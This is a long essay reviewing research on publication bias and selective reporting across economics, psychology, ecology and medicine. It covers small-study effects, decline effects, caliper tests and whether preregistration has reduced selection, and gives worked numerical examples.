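Doucouliagos and Stanley (2008), in *Theory Competition and Selectivity*, argue that researchers often keep analysing their data until they are satisfied with the results, and that the prevailing theory affects what satisfies them. Economists agree that people buy less water when the price rises, so someone who finds the opposite will suspect a mistake and try another analysis. But economists disagree about whether trade unions raise or lower productivity. Richard Freeman, James Medoff and their supporters report that unions raise it, while economists with a more conventional model report that unions lower it. A researcher can therefore defend either result, and a reviewer has less reason to object.

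To test this, Doucouliagos and Stanley gathered 65 meta-analyses covering about 2,000 studies. For each area, they regressed the reported effects on their standard errors to estimate the small-study effect, and used the size of the slope as their measure of selectivity. If there were no real effect and researchers reported only significant results, the slope would be roughly 2, because every estimate would have to be about twice its standard error. Based on simulations, Doucouliagos and Stanley treat a slope below 1 as little to modest selectivity, one between 1 and 2 as substantial, and one above 2 as severe, provided that the larger slopes are statistically significant. The average was 1.65, and about a third of the areas fell into each category.

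Three of the areas show how much this can matter:

| Area | Do economists disagree about the direction? | Slope | Average reported effect | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions and productivity (correlation) | Yes | 0.56 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| Price and water demand (elasticity) | No | 2.86 | −0.39 | −0.082 |
| Common currency and trade (increase) | No | 3.85 | 136% | 1.2% |

Across all 65 areas, the slope averaged 2.04 where theory permitted only one direction, which indicates severe selectivity, and was 1.10 lower where theory permitted both, which indicates modest selectivity. This distinction alone accounted for 27% of the variation between areas. Areas that Doucouliagos and Stanley judged to be under considerable debate had slopes 1.16 lower than the rest, and areas based on demand theory had slopes 0.97 higher. The difference for competition shrank only to 0.91 when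 they also controlled for demand theory, whether the area belonged to macroeconomics, and whether the theory predicted a null result.

It is less certain which way the causation runs. Doucouliagos and Stanley decided whether theory permitted both positive and negative effects partly by reading literature reviews. A reviewer who sees mixed results in print is more likely to describe the theory as open, so low selectivity could make theories appear to compete. To address this, they predicted competition from other variables, including the strength of the corrected evidence, and the association remained (−1.35). But one of those variables was the amount of debate, which mixed results could also increase.

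The slope can also miss selection that runs in both directions. If one school publishes only significant positive results and its rivals publish only significant negative ones, the exaggerations roughly cancel and the slope can be close to zero. The average of the literature would then be about right, which helps anyone who relies on it. But null results would be as scarce as before, and most individual papers would overstate their effects. Competition between theories may therefore do more to correct the average than to reduce selective reporting.

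The main problem for the claim about ageing is that each area has one slope for its whole history. Areas with rival theories may have been less selective from their first paper onwards, without changing over time. The comparison supports a claim about time only if areas acquire rival theories as they age. Some do, but the demand studies are a counterexample. The law of demand is one of the oldest ideas in economics, and economists' confidence in it makes contrary results hard to publish. An area could also go through a period of open debate, settle on an answer and then become more selective again.

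### Shrinking effects in ecology

Much of the research on how literatures change with age concerns the decline effect, the tendency of reported effects to shrink in later studies. If early papers report inflated effects and later papers do not, selective reporting may have declined over that time.

Ecologists disagree about whether published effect sizes shrink over time. In 2002, Michael Jennions and Anders Møller found a small but significant decline with publication year across 44 meta-analyses in ecology and evolutionary biology. Twenty years later, Laura Costello and Jeremy Fox assembled 466 ecological meta-analyses with more than 100,000 effect sizes and regressed effect size on publication year in each one. They found a significant decline in only about 5% of the meta-analyses, which is close to what chance alone might produce, and concluded that decline effects are rare.

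Yang, Lagisz and Nakagawa reanalysed the data from *Decline effects are rare in ecology* in a comment of the same title that disputes the paper. They objected to counting significant results because most of the individual tests were too weak to detect a decline. The median power was 17%, and only about 3% of the meta-analyses had power of 80% or more. They instead pooled the 466 slopes, giving more weight to the precise ones, which raised the power to 92%. The pooled slope was −0.0034 a year on a standardised scale, with an interval from −0.0054 to −0.0014. They found little variation between meta-analyses, and no sign that the decline was weaker in more recent ones.

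The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. A decline of 0.0034 a year adds up to about 0.03 in a decade, which a single meta-analysis will rarely detect but 466 together can. Pooling is the better way to test for an average decline. However, most of the decline came from studies that report correlations, where the slope was −0.0084. The decline was not statistically significant for the other types of effect size. Low power also may not fully explain why so few of the individual tests were significant. If half of the tests had at least a 17% chance of finding a real decline, roughly a tenth of all the tests should have been significant, even if the other half did no better than chance. The declines assumed in the power calculation may therefore have been too large.

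In Fanelli and colleagues' study of other fields, the decline in reported effects with publication year was not significant in the main analysis, but it was in all the robustness checks. Further analysis suggested that most or all of the decline came from the very earliest studies, with no steady fall afterwards. Differences in precision explained about 27% of the variation in reported effects, compared with 0.4% for the decline effect.

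Pietschnig and colleagues examined 36 effects from 22 meta-analyses in the journal *Intelligence*, with a combined sample of over 697,000. Effects declined about twice as often as they grew, and the declines from the first study were about twice as large as the increases. First studies had much lower power for effects that later declined than for effects that later grew. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore think the declines are mainly caused by low power in the initial study, which inflates any estimate that reaches significance.

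Early results also influence which topics become research areas. *Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis* (2019) examines how earlier results affect whether anyone runs another study and when someone writes a meta-analysis. A misleadingly large first result may attract many replications, and someone may write a meta-analysis once later results disagree with it. If a hundred researchers each test a new idea and others follow up only the most impressive results, the follow-up studies will find smaller effects on average, even if journals publish every study and reporting does not improve.

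### Separating shrinking effects from falling selectivity

A published effect can shrink for at least three unrelated reasons: researchers may have become less selective, the true effect may have become smaller, or samples may have grown. In the hypothetical area below, the average published effect falls from 0.30 to 0.20 over ten years in each case. The published effect equals the true effect plus the selectivity slope times the standard error.

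| | At the start | After ten years: less selectivity | After ten years: smaller true effect | After ten years: larger samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Selectivity slope | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Typical standard error | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Typical published effect | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Published effect in a very precise study (standard error 0.02) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

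A regression of effect size on publication year alone would give the same result in all three cases. Comparing very precise studies with typical ones helps to distinguish the cases. When selectivity falls, the typical study's estimate drops by 0.10, but the very precise study's drops by only 0.02 because it was only slightly exaggerated to begin with. When the true effect shrinks, both fall by the same amount. When samples grow, a study of any given precision reports the same effect as before, and the average falls only because there are fewer imprecise studies.

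A regression can use this difference to test for a change in selectivity within one area:

effect = *a* + *b* × SE + *c* × year + *d* × (SE × year)

SE is the standard error, and year is the number of years since the area's first study. The coefficient *b* is the small-study effect at the start, and *c* is the yearly change in effects unrelated to precision. The slope on the standard error in a given year is *b* + *d* × year, so if *b* is positive, a negative *d* means the slope flattens over time. In the table, *d* is −0.1 when selectivity falls and zero in the other two cases.

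As with the small-study effect itself, a change in who takes part in small studies can flatten the slope, and so can rising power. In the earlier example with a fixed publication rule, the average exaggeration fell from 0.62 to 0.27 standard errors as power rose from 35% to 80%, so the slope may flatten in an area where samples grow even if researchers hide the same share of null results. The regression also fits a straight line to the relationship between exaggeration and standard error, which is curved. A negative *d* is therefore consistent with falling selectivity but does not prove it.

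*Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude* (Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, 2023) examines 87 meta-analyses in ecology and evolutionary biology. The researchers put the standard error and the publication year into the same regression and found strong evidence of both small-study and decline effects. Because they accounted for precision, larger samples are unlikely to explain the whole decline. But their model has no product term, so it gives the small-study effect the same slope in every year and cannot detect a change in selectivity. They also mention that journals may publish significant results faster than null ones. If so, effects would decline as the delayed null results arrived, even if the share of null results eventually published never changed.

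Another approach is to let a selection model's publication probabilities vary by year. Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy did this for studies of the minimum wage in *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017), using data from 2000 to 2015. For each year, they compared the probability of publishing other kinds of result with that of publishing a significant negative effect on employment, which textbook theory predicts. They found no sign that these relative probabilities changed over time (p = 0.7).

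This is a more direct test than a decline in effect sizes, and it doesn't support the ageing view. It isn't strong evidence against that view either, because a p-value of 0.7 is also compatible with a change too small to detect in these data. The data may also begin too late to include most of any fall in selective reporting that contradiction caused. David Card and Alan Krueger had already reported signs of publication bias in minimum-wage research in 1995, and economists were arguing about the direction of the effect well before 2000.

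Research on bisphosphonates, a class of drugs for bone disease, suggests that a research area can partly correct itself. *Accumulating Evidence*, a 2025 conference poster, tracked bias in studies of whether these drugs are associated with the death of bone tissue in the jaw. It measured bias with a ratio on which 1 would mean none. The ratio rose from 0.42 in 2008 to 0.66 in 2025, so the bias had eased but not disappeared. It was larger in observational studies than in randomised trials. If each year's figure pools all the studies published up to then, as the title suggests, newer studies may have improved more than the ratios show, because the older, more biased studies are still included. Even so, readers who relied on the whole literature would still get a biased answer.

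Two literatures are too few to show what usually happens. A better test would estimate *d* in hundreds of areas and pool the results, as Yang, Lagisz and Nakagawa did with the slopes for publication year. Economists have assembled much of the data this needs. *Credibility in Economics*, a reanalysis on Schimmack's website, describes an open dataset of 368 meta-analyses containing 167,753 estimates with their standard errors. The dataset also identifies the original studies, so researchers could look up any missing publication years.

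Such a dataset could also help to separate the effects of ageing from those of reform. Within a single area, its age and the calendar year increase together, so a negative *d* would fit either view. With areas that started in different decades, analysts could compare a young area and an old one in the same year. If the ageing view is right, the slope should be flatter in the old area.

### How a discipline's average can change when no area does

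Averages for a whole discipline cannot replace tests within areas, because the mix of areas changes. Suppose a discipline has 100 studies. Eighty belong to an area with a selectivity slope of 2.0 and twenty to an area with a slope of 0.5, so the average is 1.7. Ten years later, a new area with a slope of 0.5 has added 100 studies a decade to the discipline's output:

| | Slope | Studies in the first decade | Studies in the second decade |
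|---|---|---|---|
| Area with one accepted theory | 2.0 | 80 | 80 |
| Area with rival theories | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| New area with rival theories | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Average slope for the discipline | | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The average falls by about a third, even though researchers in the two original areas report their results as they did before. The effect could be large in practice because selectivity varies widely between areas. In the 65 areas of economics, the standard deviation of the slopes was 1.03, which is larger than the fall in this example.

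The mix of young and old areas can also hide a real improvement. Suppose every area starts with a slope of 2.0 and drops to 1.0 after ten years. If new areas keep opening, so that half of the discipline's studies always come from young areas, the average will stay at 1.5 even though every area corrects itself. The discipline's average is therefore weak evidence about the ageing view, whether it falls or stays flat.

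Trends across a whole discipline combine changes in how researchers report results with changes in what they study. In *How did empirical economic research improve over the last decades*, Brodeur, Bruns and colleagues tracked changes in economics from 1998 to 2019 using 578,132 statistical tests from 3,746 articles, and any trend in such data combines both kinds of change. Fanelli and colleagues report that some patterns of bias may have become modestly stronger over time, particularly in the social sciences. That fits poorly with the idea that science steadily corrects itself, but it could also reflect a growing share of research in young areas.

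The psychology results have the same weakness, though it is less serious because Bogdan found that fragile p-values declined in every subdiscipline. A shift from social to clinical psychology, for instance, could not produce a decline in both. But researchers may have moved from hard-to-replicate topics to more reliable ones within each subdiscipline. That would also be a kind of self-correction, though it would come from abandoning unreliable areas rather than reporting their results more fully.

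## The case that selection persists

Sceptics doubt that reform or age has changed much. Researchers still need publications to win jobs, tenure and grants, and *Estimating the extent of selective reporting* (Bruns, Deressa and colleagues, 2024) describes selective reporting as a response to that need. A failed replication may embarrass a researcher, but it can come years after the original paper has helped her career. While the incentives stay the same, researchers can comply with a new rule and still select results in ways it doesn't cover, for instance by registering a study and never publishing it.

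Sceptics claim that null results are still much less likely to be published than significant ones, and that this has improved little or not at all. The first claim is about the level of selection and the second is about the trend, so they need different evidence. Most of the large surveys measure only the level.

### How few articles use the new practices

In *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology*, Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2024) checked a random sample of 200 empirical articles published in psychology journals in 2022. They found a preregistration that they could open and read for 7% of the articles (confidence interval 2.5% to 12%). In a second sample, from the 50 psychology journals with the highest impact factors, the figure was 14%. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found about 2% for 2014–2017. Other transparent practices had also become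 more common from a very low base, with 14% of articles sharing their raw data and 8.5% sharing their analysis code in 2022.

Preregistration has grown quickly but is still too rare to have had much direct effect on the whole field. Schimmack's discovery rates for 2010–2020 imply that a null result in psychology was about 40% as likely to appear as a significant one. If preregistration eliminated selective reporting in 7% of studies and changed nothing in the others, the average relative likelihood would rise only to about 44%. Any larger improvement would have to come from something else, such as bigger samples or a general change in what authors expect journals to accept.

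The low uptake of preregistration counts against the idea that psychologists now work under new rules. Hardwicke and colleagues also cite an assessment of 90 psychology journals, most of which had no explicit policy on a range of transparent practices. But low uptake doesn't show that preregistration fails when researchers use it. About 70% of the articles in the main sample were also non-experimental, and some non-experimental research doesn't test a hypothesis that could be registered.

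### The growing share of positive results

The best-known evidence that selection is getting worse comes from *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (Fanelli, 2012). Fanelli read over 4,600 papers from all disciplines, published between 1990 and 2007, that claimed to have tested a hypothesis. The share that supported their hypothesis rose from 70% to 86%. The increase was stronger in the social sciences and in some biomedical fields.

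Fanelli's data measure the share of papers reporting positive results, which could rise from 70% to 86% with or without a change in selectivity. If a null result was always one-fifth as likely to appear as a significant one, the rise would occur if the share of all tests that reached significance, published or not, went from 32% to 55%, for instance because power increased. If that share instead stayed at 32%, null results must have gone from 0.2 to about 0.08 times as likely to appear as significant ones.

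de Winter and Dodou (2015), in *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, identify some problems with the count itself. Fanelli classified the papers from 2000–2007 first and those from the 1990s afterwards, so a gradual change in his judgement could look like a change in science. He also knew which discipline each paper came from. And the absolute number of negative results did not fall, despite the paper's title. They became a smaller share of the papers that tested a hypothesis.

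de Winter and Dodou then searched the abstracts of papers from 1990 to 2013 for several signs of positive and negative results, and the signs pointed in different directions. The share of abstracts with a p-value from .041 to .049 grew about tenfold, while the share with one from .051 to .059 grew less than fourfold. That is what more p-hacking would produce. But the expression "p > 0.05" became 4.8 times as common and "p < 0.05" only 1.4 times, which suggests that authors were reporting null results more often. de Winter and Dodou think that questionable practices contributed to these trends, along with harmless changes such as more quantitative research and more structured abstracts. Their data and Fanelli's both end before most of the reforms in psychology could have had an effect, so they describe the period that the reformers were reacting to.

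The Swedish study *Publication bias, time-lag bias, and place-of-publication bias in social intervention research* (Olsson and Sundell, 2023) covers a longer period, with 527 controlled trials of psychological, social and behavioural programmes that appeared between 1990 and 2019. Reporting improved greatly. The average article included fewer than five of 17 recommended items in the 1990s and nearly 12 in 2015–2019. The share with a published protocol rose from zero to 58%, and the share that stated a primary outcome rose from 6% to 72%. Yet neither the share of trials with a significant effect nor the average effect size changed detectably. Published protocols were about as common among trials with null results (30%) as among those with significant ones (32%).

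Sceptics can reasonably say that these researchers changed how they described their trials without changing what they found. But this study, too, counts positive results, and the share of articles discussing statistical power rose from 3% to 66%. If the trials did become more powerful, the share of significant results should have risen, but a simultaneous decline in selection could have cancelled out that increase.

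The trials may also have had less selective reporting to remove. Only 54% reported a significant effect, far below the shares Fanelli found. In 40% of the trials, the comparison group received another named programme, so a null result could mean that two treatments worked equally well. That finding is useful and probably easier to publish than a treatment's failure to beat no treatment.

### The break at .05 in psychology

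Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, estimates selective reporting over time. He used software to extract 487,996 test results from 35,515 articles published in American Psychological Association journals between 1975 and 2017. He then applied a caliper test, comparing the number of p-values just below .05 (from .039) with the number just above it (up to .0626). Because the .05 threshold is only a convention, the two groups should be about the same size if there is no selection.

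Across the whole period, about 61% of these p-values fell on the significant side. If *C* is that share and the only cause is that null results went unpublished, the fraction of null results missing is

missing = 2 − 1 ÷ *C*

which gives 37%. If p-hacking was the only cause, researchers would have had to turn about 8% of their null results into significant ones, assuming that half of their hypotheses were true and that the true effects were of medium size. The test can't tell the two practices apart.

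The caliper share is well suited to measuring a trend because power hardly affects it. In the earlier hypothetical example, higher power alone cut the gap between discovery rates by more than half, but it would have raised the caliper share only from 83% to 84%. A fall in the caliper share would therefore be better evidence of less selection than a fall in fragile p-values, such as the one Bogdan found.

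Schneck found no substantial fall in selective reporting. His main measure and one with a wider window around p = .05 showed a small, unstable decline in recent years. Estimates from the narrowest window rose slightly but were very volatile. Statistical power began to rise after 2010. In 2017, the average test had a 68% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, compared with 59% over the whole period. Sceptics expect this pattern of larger samples and much the same selection.

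Schneck's results also make it less convincing to explain Fanelli's trend in psychology by rising statistical power rather than selective reporting. Power in the field changed little before 2010, so it probably did not cause a large increase in positive results between 1990 and 2007.

Schneck's results for separate areas of psychology conflict with Schimmack's. Schimmack found that social and personality psychology had improved since the crisis and that cognitive psychology had not. Schneck found that selection had recently increased in social psychology and dropped steeply in cognitive psychology. Greater statistical power could explain part of the conflict. If social psychologists recruited larger samples but kept selecting results as before, Schimmack's expected discovery rate would rise and Schneck's caliper share would not fall. That doesn't explain the result for cognitive psychology.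 Estimates for single areas over a few years are also noisy in both analyses.

Schneck's data have serious limits. His software mostly missed the tests of each article's main hypothesis, where selection may be stronger. In articles with five or fewer tests, where a larger share should be main results, about 65% of the p-values near the threshold were significant, which would mean that 45% of null results were missing. His estimates of power and selection are also inconsistent with his data. They imply that at most 70% of tests should be significant even if every hypothesis were true, but 73% were, so either power or selection must be higher than he estimated.

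The timing of Schneck's series matters more for the question of decline. The series ends in 2017, and an article from that year may report a study that began well before the reforms. Olsson and Sundell's Swedish trials took an average of 65 months from start to publication. Laboratory experiments are faster, but the last few years of the series still contain a lot of work from early in the crisis. Schimmack placed most of the improvement in psychology after 2015, so Schneck could have missed much of it.

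### How much selection remains across disciplines

*Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of the level of selective reporting. It covers over 68,000 meta-analyses with more than 700,000 estimates. For each meta-analysis, the researchers fitted statistical models that differed in whether they assumed a real effect and whether they assumed that publication depended on the results. The selection models represented selection either as missing results on the wrong side of a significance threshold or as a small-study effect. The researchers then averaged all the models, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better, and compared the result with the average without the selection models.

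| Field | Median probability of an effect, before correction | After correction | Median effect size, before correction | After correction | Average published effect ÷ average corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 99.9% | 29.7% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 2.2 |
| Psychology | 98.9% | 55.7% | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.4 |
| Environmental sciences | 99.8% | 70.7% | 0.62 | 0.43 | 1.8 |
| Medicine | 38.0% | 29.7% | 0.24 | 0.13 | 1.6 |

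The effect sizes are in standard deviations. The probabilities start from even odds that an effect exists, so 29.7% means the evidence favours no effect by about 2.4 to 1, which is weak evidence by the usual conventions. Correction therefore takes the typical economics meta-analysis from near certainty that an effect exists to near ignorance about whether it does, which falls far short of showing that the effect is absent.

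Economics looks especially bad partly because its meta-analyses are large. The median one contains 66 estimates, compared with five in medicine, and slight exaggerations in many estimates compound into a large exaggeration of the total evidence. Per estimate, selection inflated the evidence by a factor of 1.15 in economics and 1.27 in psychology. Medicine had the lowest factor, at 1.05, and the smallest fall in probability, but its median effect size still fell by nearly half, a larger proportion than in psychology.

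Medicine adopted registration first and seems to have the least inflated evidence. Supporters of the norms view might cite this, but comparing fields at one time can't show whether registration is the cause. Bartoš and colleagues mention registration as one possible reason, but they give others. Most medical meta-analyses had little evidence for an effect before correction, so correction had less to remove. Medical researchers may have less freedom because their methods are more standardised. Many medical outcomes are also side effects, and researchers don't hope to find a significant increase in those.

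### Where the excess results are in economics

Bruns and colleagues used 70,399 estimates from 192 meta-analyses to estimate how many significant results economists would have published without selection. For each research area, they estimated the true effect from the most powerful studies where there were enough of them, and otherwise corrected for the small-study effect. They then used each estimate's standard error to calculate how likely it was to be significant, and added up these probabilities.

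For example, if the true effect is 0.10 and the standard error is also 0.10, an estimate reported without selection has about a 17% chance of being significant. A hundred such estimates should include about 17 significant ones. If 45 are published as significant, the excess is 28, or 62% of the significant results. In the real data, Bruns and colleagues put the excess at 57.7% of significant results. It rises to 71.9% if the true effects are only half as large as they estimated, which is plausible because methods of this kind tend to overestimate true effects.

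The excess was mostly among p-values below .001, with relatively little just below .05. If economists who want a significant result keep adjusting a regression until it is overwhelmingly significant, two measures of progress, caliper tests and counts of fragile p-values, will miss most of what they did. Psychologists may behave differently, since they more often need new participants to strengthen a result, but a fall in fragile p-values could in principle mean that researchers had learned to p-hack further below .05.

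Real differences in effects between places could also explain why there are so many tiny p-values. Bruns and colleagues assume that each research area has one true effect. If a minimum wage reduces employment in some places but not in others, some highly significant estimates will be correct for the place studied, but the method will count them as excess. Bruns and colleagues reply that most of the variation among estimates in economics comes from choices of method, which are what allow researchers to select which results to report.

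Selection was weaker in experimental research, in microeconomics, and in areas with at least some adequately powered studies. Weaker selection is expected in experiments because they leave researchers fewer choices after the data arrive, but the comparison rests on only 1,787 experimental estimates. Macroeconomics supplies 64% of all the estimates, so the overall figure mainly describes regressions on national statistics, and it would be a mistake to apply it to field experiments in economics.

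### The dispute over leading economics journals

Selective reporting remains a problem in leading economics journals, according to *Selective and (mis)leading economics journals* by Askarov, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2024), which examined 22,281 estimates from 31 of them. Median power was only 7%, and the share of significant results was 19 percentage points higher than it should have been. The paper estimated that 56% of the significant results were due to selection. For the top five journals the figure was 66%, according to the abstract as quoted in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Department of Uh-Oh, economic research edition* (2024). An earlier survey by Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2017), *The Power of Bias in Economics Research*, had put median power at 18% or less. The two figures don't establish that power fell, because the earlier survey was not limited to leading journals.

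*Credibility in Economics*, the z-curve analysis on Schimmack's website, uses the same data but disputes how bad this is. It first objects to using the median, because the mean determines how many significant results to expect. If seven tests have 5% power and three have 80%, the median is 5% but the mean is about 28%. Askarov and colleagues' own method gives a mean of about 27% for the full database, which also covers research outside the leading journals. The 7% is also further from chance than it looks, because their calculation counts only significant results in the expected direction, and a test of a non-existent effect would produce those 2.5% of the time rather than 5%.

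Z-curve estimates an expected discovery rate of 27% for the full database, compared with an observed rate of 51%. Those rates imply that a null estimate was about 0.36 times as likely to appear as a significant one. The two sides therefore largely agree about selection, but they disagree about what it means for the significant results. The reanalysis estimates that 69% of these would be significant again in an exact repetition, because the tests that reached significance were mostly those with higher power. It also estimates that at most about 14% are false positives.

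Whether 69% is right depends on what produced the tiny p-values that Bruns and colleagues also found. Z-curve treats a very small p-value as a sign of a powerful study. If the effects economists study vary, that is reasonable, and much of the supposed excess consists of genuine findings. If economists produced the tiny p-values by trying many regressions, z-curve will overestimate power and underestimate selection. Neither analysis can determine which explanation is correct because both start from published estimates. *Credibility in Economics* cites a project in which 61% of economics findings replicated, but those findings came from laboratory experiments, the kind of research in which Bruns and colleagues found less selection.

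Several of these results are not independent. Hristos Doucouliagos and T. D. Stanley co-wrote all four surveys of economics discussed here, including the one that also covers other disciplines, and the surveys' collections of meta-analyses overlap. If the meta-analysts who compiled the original data made a common mistake, all four surveys would probably repeat it.

### Evidence that selection is milder

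Other research on meta-analyses has found much less cause for concern. In *Estimating publication bias in meta-analyses of peer-reviewed studies*, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020) asked whether meta-analyses are as compromised as the studies in them. They estimated publication bias separately in 63 meta-analyses of at least 40 studies each, from *PLOS ONE*, leading medical and psychology journals, and a database of developmental psychology. Their estimates suggest that selection in this literature is generally mild.

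van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen (2019), in *Publication bias examined in meta-analyses from psychology and medicine*, started from 83 meta-analyses in the journal *Psychological Bulletin* and 499 Cochrane systematic reviews of medical evidence. They tested only groups of studies whose true effects seemed to be the same, because the tests for bias perform badly otherwise. They too found weak evidence, suggestive of mild bias. Only 28.9% of the individual results in the psychology groups were significant, and only 18.9% in the medical ones.

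Those percentages are hard to reconcile with severe selection. If a null result were one-fifth as likely to appear as a significant one, the true rate of significant results would have to be about 7.5% in the psychology groups and 4.5% in the medical ones. Even if none of the tested effects existed, 5% of results would be significant by chance. So selection that strong is nearly impossible in the medical groups, and in the psychology groups it would require almost every study to have very low statistical power.

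However, the sample is unusual, because only 3.8% of the groups of studies in the *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analyses were uniform enough to test. Large effects that vary from study to study, which are common in psychology, would rarely qualify.

A more general explanation is that meta-analysts and authors care about different numbers. An author builds a paper around its most striking result. A meta-analyst may want a figure from the same paper that the author considered unimportant and had no reason to manipulate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026) describes a sample of 200 papers in which 89.6% of 3,066 claims were statistically significant. Someone who reads papers for their claims therefore sees a much more selected set of results than someone who reads a meta-analysis, and both groups of researchers could be right about the results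 they examined.

### Why a high level does not refute a decline

Selection may have been worse in the past even where it is still severe. Schimmack estimates that *Psychological Science* improved a great deal after its reforms but was still only about a third as likely to publish a null result as a significant one. Both supporters and sceptics of the view that these norms reduce selection could cite his estimates.

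Meta-analyses are particularly slow to reveal an improvement because they include old studies. Suppose researchers in one area run the same number of studies every year from 2000 to 2019. Through 2014, a null result is 0.2 times as likely to be reported as a significant one. From 2015, it is 0.6 times as likely. A meta-analysis in 2020 would combine fifteen years at the old rate with five at the new one, and would estimate an average of 0.3. Null results would have become three times as likely to be reported, but the meta-analysis would still indicate strong selection.

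A survey of meta-analyses adds a second delay, because a meta-analysis from 2014 can't contain any studies from after the change. If half of the surveyed meta-analyses were that old, the average would fall to 0.25. The psychology meta-analyses in Bartoš and colleagues' survey appeared between 2008 and 2018, and the economics ones date back as far as 1967. Most of the studies they contain must have been designed before anyone in either field had heard of a registered report. The survey is therefore poor evidence about what researchers do now, though it is good evidence about the existing literature.

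Replication projects avoid part of this problem because they can select papers by date. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* repeated tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effects. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline is normal when researchers repeat only positive results, but one this large suggests that the effects in the original literature were considerably exaggerated.

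The success rate did not change significantly with the year of publication (p = 0.14), but the sample was too small to show that the first years of reform achieved nothing. With 82 papers from each half of the decade, the project had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 22 percentage points, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. Replication rates also depend on power and on the choice of topic, so even a clear trend would not have shown that selective reporting had changed. The newest papers in the project date from 2018, when very few psychologists were preregistering their studies.

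## Is registration the cause of the decline

Journals have required registration more widely than any other reform, so it is the most obvious candidate cause where selective reporting has declined. The evidence so far gives limited support to that explanation. Publication bias fell among anesthesiology trials even though researchers had registered only 21% of the later trials before they began, and the z-curve analysis of *Psychological Science* up to 2024 found only small effects of preregistration.

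A convincing test would choose studies at random, require their authors to register, and compare what those authors published with what others published. The available comparisons isolate the cause less well. Some compare the years before a rule with the years after it, when many other things also changed. Others compare registered and unregistered studies from the same years, but researchers choose whether to register. The best design follows journals that changed a policy alongside journals that didn't, but that policy was unrelated to registration.

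### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The largest change comes from a study with one of the weaker designs. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Each trial tested a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease and cost more than $500,000 a year.

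| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 | 2 |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Used a placebo for comparison | 18 | 16 |
| Paper named a primary outcome | 23 | 25 |

The share of trials with a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. Unpublished trials can't explain much of this, because an earlier review found that 97% of the institute's trials of this size were published. If registration was responsible, it must have worked by stopping investigators from choosing their primary outcome after they saw the results. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If investigators had been free to make one of those measures their primary outcome, as many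 as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have claimed success, almost exactly the earlier rate.

That match is suggestive, but it holds only if every investigator who had a better outcome available switched to it. Most of the early papers named a primary outcome, so someone could check them against the original protocols and count the switches. Kaplan and Irvin did not do this. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials had started before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so their investigators must have registered them partway through. Registering late could still have committed them to an outcome before they saw the results, but it could not have affected how they designed the trials.

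Several other things could have made benefits rarer. The share of trials with a placebo barely changed, so Kaplan and Irvin reject the explanation that newer trials compared treatments with effective drugs, which are harder to beat than a placebo. They take more seriously the possibility that ordinary care for heart patients kept improving, leaving less for a new treatment to add. This would make benefits rarer even in placebo trials, since patients in both groups usually receive ordinary care as well.

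The hypotheses may also have become less promising. Kaplan and Irvin doubt this because regulators had already approved all the treatments. But a drug that works for its approved use can still fail for a new one. Eight of the later trials tested hormones, vitamins or omega-3 fatty acids, compared with two or three of the earlier ones. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. The institute may have preferred questions on which experts were undecided.

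The trials' primary outcomes also changed, but this accounts for little of the fall. About half of the early trials used a measurement such as blood pressure or artery width, which is easier to shift than a death rate, and only four of the later trials did. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, roughly 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

Deaths from all causes offer a partial check, because investigators can't easily redefine them. Five early trials found a significant reduction in deaths, compared with at most one later trial. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), but if it is real, the treatments or the patients must have changed, not just the reporting.

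Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't establish causation. In work circulated in 2015, Fang and Humphreys compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals began to require registration. They found no sign that the rule had changed the distribution near the significance thresholds. The heart trials therefore make it plausible that registration prevented some switching of outcomes, but we can't tell from them how much of the 49-point fall it caused.

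### Registered and unregistered experiments in economics

Comparing registered and unregistered studies from the same years largely avoids confusing the effect of registration with other changes over time. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised experiments that 15 leading economics journals published from 2018 to 2021. They found no evidence that preregistration by itself reduced p-hacking or publication bias, but preregistered experiments with a pre-analysis plan had less of both.

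An earlier version, *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2022), describes the comparison in detail and covers 314 articles. It counted an experiment as preregistered if its authors had registered it before the trial's end date, and as having a complete plan if the registry entry also contained a written analysis plan.

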